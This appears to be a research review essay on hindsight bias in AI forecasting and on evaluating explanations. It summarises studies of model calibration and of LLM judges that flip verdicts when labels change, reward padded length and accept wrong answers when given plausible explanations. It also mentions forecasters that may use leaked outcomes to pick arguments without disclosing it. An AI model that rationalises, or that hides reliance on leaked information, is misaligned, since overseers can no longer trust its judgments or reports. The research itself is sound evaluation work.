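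Asking agents for a graph didn't make their answers more accurate. Agents with search were right 68.8% of the time without a graph and 64.4% with one. Chi and colleagues suggest that agents can find relevant events but have trouble turning them into a probability.

A low recall score doesn't always mean poor reasoning, though. The matching rule is strict, and a more lenient one raised average recall with search and a graph from 9.8% to 14.2%. The agents usually forecast from the middle of a question's time window, so some key events may not have happened yet. The larger problem is that the reference graph is an explanation written after the outcome. Knowing the answer could affect which facts the system treats as important, as it did for Fischhoff's students. An agent that gave proper weight to a serious risk would get no credit for it if the feared event didn't happen and the graph left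 the risk out.

Human reviewers checked 492 events from these graphs. They accepted 68%, rejected 23% and left the rest undecided. They rejected events because the source didn't support them, the date was wrong or they couldn't confirm that the event had happened. They didn't check every causal link, so the scores are better evidence of agreement with a hindsight account than of valid reasoning.

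### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Judging an explanation also requires knowing how strongly its reasons support its conclusion. If soft growth is only slightly more common before interest-rate holds than before rises, an explanation that cites it should barely change a forecast. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on biology experiments.

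A model receives a hypothesis, for example, that a drug makes a certain gene less active in one type of cancer cell. It then receives up to 16 results from related experiments and outputs the probability that the hypothesis is true. The data cover drug effects, gene-editing experiments and genetic studies of human populations. Half the hypotheses are true, and always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

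Given one true and one false hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 would rate the true one higher about 74% and 75% of the time, respectively. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, mainly because their probabilities were too low overall. The researchers then trained a much smaller Qwen model to give accurate probabilities. Its best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked such pairs correctly 82% of the time.

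Igoe and colleagues also measured whether each new result changed a model's probability by the right amount. They compared the change in log-odds with how much more often hypotheses turned out to be true after such changes. A slope of 1 means the changes were the right size on average, and a lower slope means they were too large. Every model had a slope below 1. The untrained Qwen model had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning, so if it moved from 50% to 80% after seeing a result, the evidence typically justified moving to only about 55%. The best of the trained versions had a slope of 0.89, so for the same move the evidence typically justified about 77%. The slopes for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 lay between these two.

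The models also differed from experts in which evidence they treated as relevant. In the drug experiments, they gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way. All the models except the newly trained ones also gave too much weight to summaries of activity across the whole genome, which contain little information about the gene in question.

A judge that makes these errors could find an explanation compelling because it lists several weak reasons, though this is an inference, since the models received short laboratory results, not prose arguments. Training may also help less than the scores suggest. When the researchers trained a model on two of the three fields and tested it on the third, it kept only 26% to 70% of its Brier-score performance. Its probabilities were still on about the right scale, but it was worse at identifying which hypotheses were true.

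### Models as judges

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether such judges change their verdicts to suit irrelevant information. Five small models compared pairs of summaries and explained their choices. In most experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so neither deserved to win.

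The researchers changed only the labels identifying whether a summary came from a language model or an older program. In one condition, they swapped the labels, asked for a verdict and then revealed the correct labels. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first made little difference (76% to 82%). The rate fell to 5% to 22% when the judges first wrote notes with quotations and then had to score the summaries from those notes without changing the notes.

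This looks like rationalization, but the judges may also have been reacting to the correction. The swapped labels had hardly moved the direct judges towards the summary those labels favoured, so it is odd that correcting the labels changed so many verdicts. Asking the judges to reconsider without changing the labels would have helped separate the two effects. The judges with fixed notes also called 82% to 94% of unlabelled pairs a tie, whereas direct judges almost never did, and a judge that has correctly called a tie has less reason to change its verdict.

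Padding one summary with redundant text had a clearer effect, moving direct verdicts towards that summary by 4 to 11 percentage points, and by 9 to 14 points when the judges worked through the four criteria. With fixed notes, the shift was at most 2 points. These models, like the human raters in the tournament, seem to have mistaken length for quality, and giving them criteria made the error worse.

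A convincing explanation can also make a judge less critical of the answer it accompanies. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges, showing them an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The judges saw the answer alone, with a justification written afterwards, or with the reasoning another model had produced along with the answer.

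| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Justification written afterwards | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning produced with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, without clearly improving their ability to tell right from wrong. For the average judge, it made almost no difference whether the explanation came after the answer or along with it. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's terms, the likelihood ratio for an accepted answer fell from about 1.33 with no explanation to 1.24 with either kind. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did become better at rejecting wrong answers.

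When the text alone doesn't show whether an explanation is a rationalization, researchers can probe the model's activations, as Mirtaheri and Belkin did, or edit the explanation and see whether the answer changes. *TimeOmni-o1* (2026) describes a forecasting system that writes an instruction about the expected size of future values and then makes a numerical forecast. When the researchers changed the stated size, the forecast moved in the matching direction 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The forecast therefore depended on the instruction, but this doesn't show that the instruction predicted future values accurately.

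### A direct test of recognition

A direct test would show a judge who doesn't know the outcome explanations written before and after it, and compare how much each raises the judge's estimate of the probability of what happened. Dated records can show which explanation came first. Scientists use them in preregistration, where they record a hypothesis before seeing their results. But the date shouldn't decide which explanation is better, because a researcher who has seen a result can still test an older published hypothesis against it, as *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) points out.

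The judge could predict which explanations help most, and a separate group of uninformed readers could provide the standard for checking those predictions. Each reader would state a probability before and after reading one explanation, and the change in their Brier score would measure how much the explanation helped. Karvonen and colleagues similarly scored predictions against the measured effects of edits. They did not treat their investigating model's explanations as the truth, because many were compelling but probably incomplete or partly wrong.

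Writers who know the outcome will nearly always argue for the right side. If a central bank held its rate, nearly every explanation written after the decision would argue for a hold, while some written before it would argue for a rise. A reader who believed every explanation would therefore guess the outcome more accurately from those written afterward, even if their reasons were poor. To prevent this, experimenters should tell some writers the true outcome and others a false one, then compare only explanations that argue for the same decision.

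The explanations should also be equally long, because raters reward length. The same people or models should write both kinds, because a judge might otherwise tell them apart by the author's style. In informal trials, Underwood and colleagues found that leading models were very good at telling passages written by language models from authentic historical ones.

Every writer should work from the same background file, containing only information from before the decision. A checker could then remove any later information that slipped into the explanations. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method for finding it, which splits an explanation into single claims and determines when each first became public knowledge or could have been inferred from it. Any claim dated after the forecast is a leak. Removing leaks wouldn't remove the outcome's influence on which facts a writer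 chose, but the test is meant to examine that influence.

Finally, the judge must not know the outcome. A model qualifies if its training ended before the event and it can't search for news. Finishing the experiment before the bank's decision would be safer still. The experimenters could tell half the writers that the bank had held its rate and the other half that it had raised it, then record the judge's choices before the meeting. If the bank then held or raised its rate, half the writers would have been told the truth, and nobody involved could have known which half. But an invented outcome lacks the news coverage and commentary that follow a real one, so this version might understate the effect of hindsight.

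The test would need many events. If a judge chose correctly 56% of the time, as the markers might with single forecasts, the test would need about 540 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from guessing. Ten pairs of explanations for one meeting would not count as ten independent comparisons, because they would all depend on the same decision.

No published study appears to have run this test. Alur and colleagues came close when they had a model check confident, correct forecasts for signs that the forecaster had access to the outcome, such as using the past tense for a future event. But the judge was not blind to the fact that the forecast was right, and its instructions were to report only clear cases. It would miss a forecaster that used the outcome to choose its arguments without mentioning it. The full test may be difficult, because Li and colleagues found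 that models' reasoning had a similar structure whether or not they could have learned the outcome in training. They concluded that differences in accuracy were a more reliable sign of leakage than anything in the reasoning traces.
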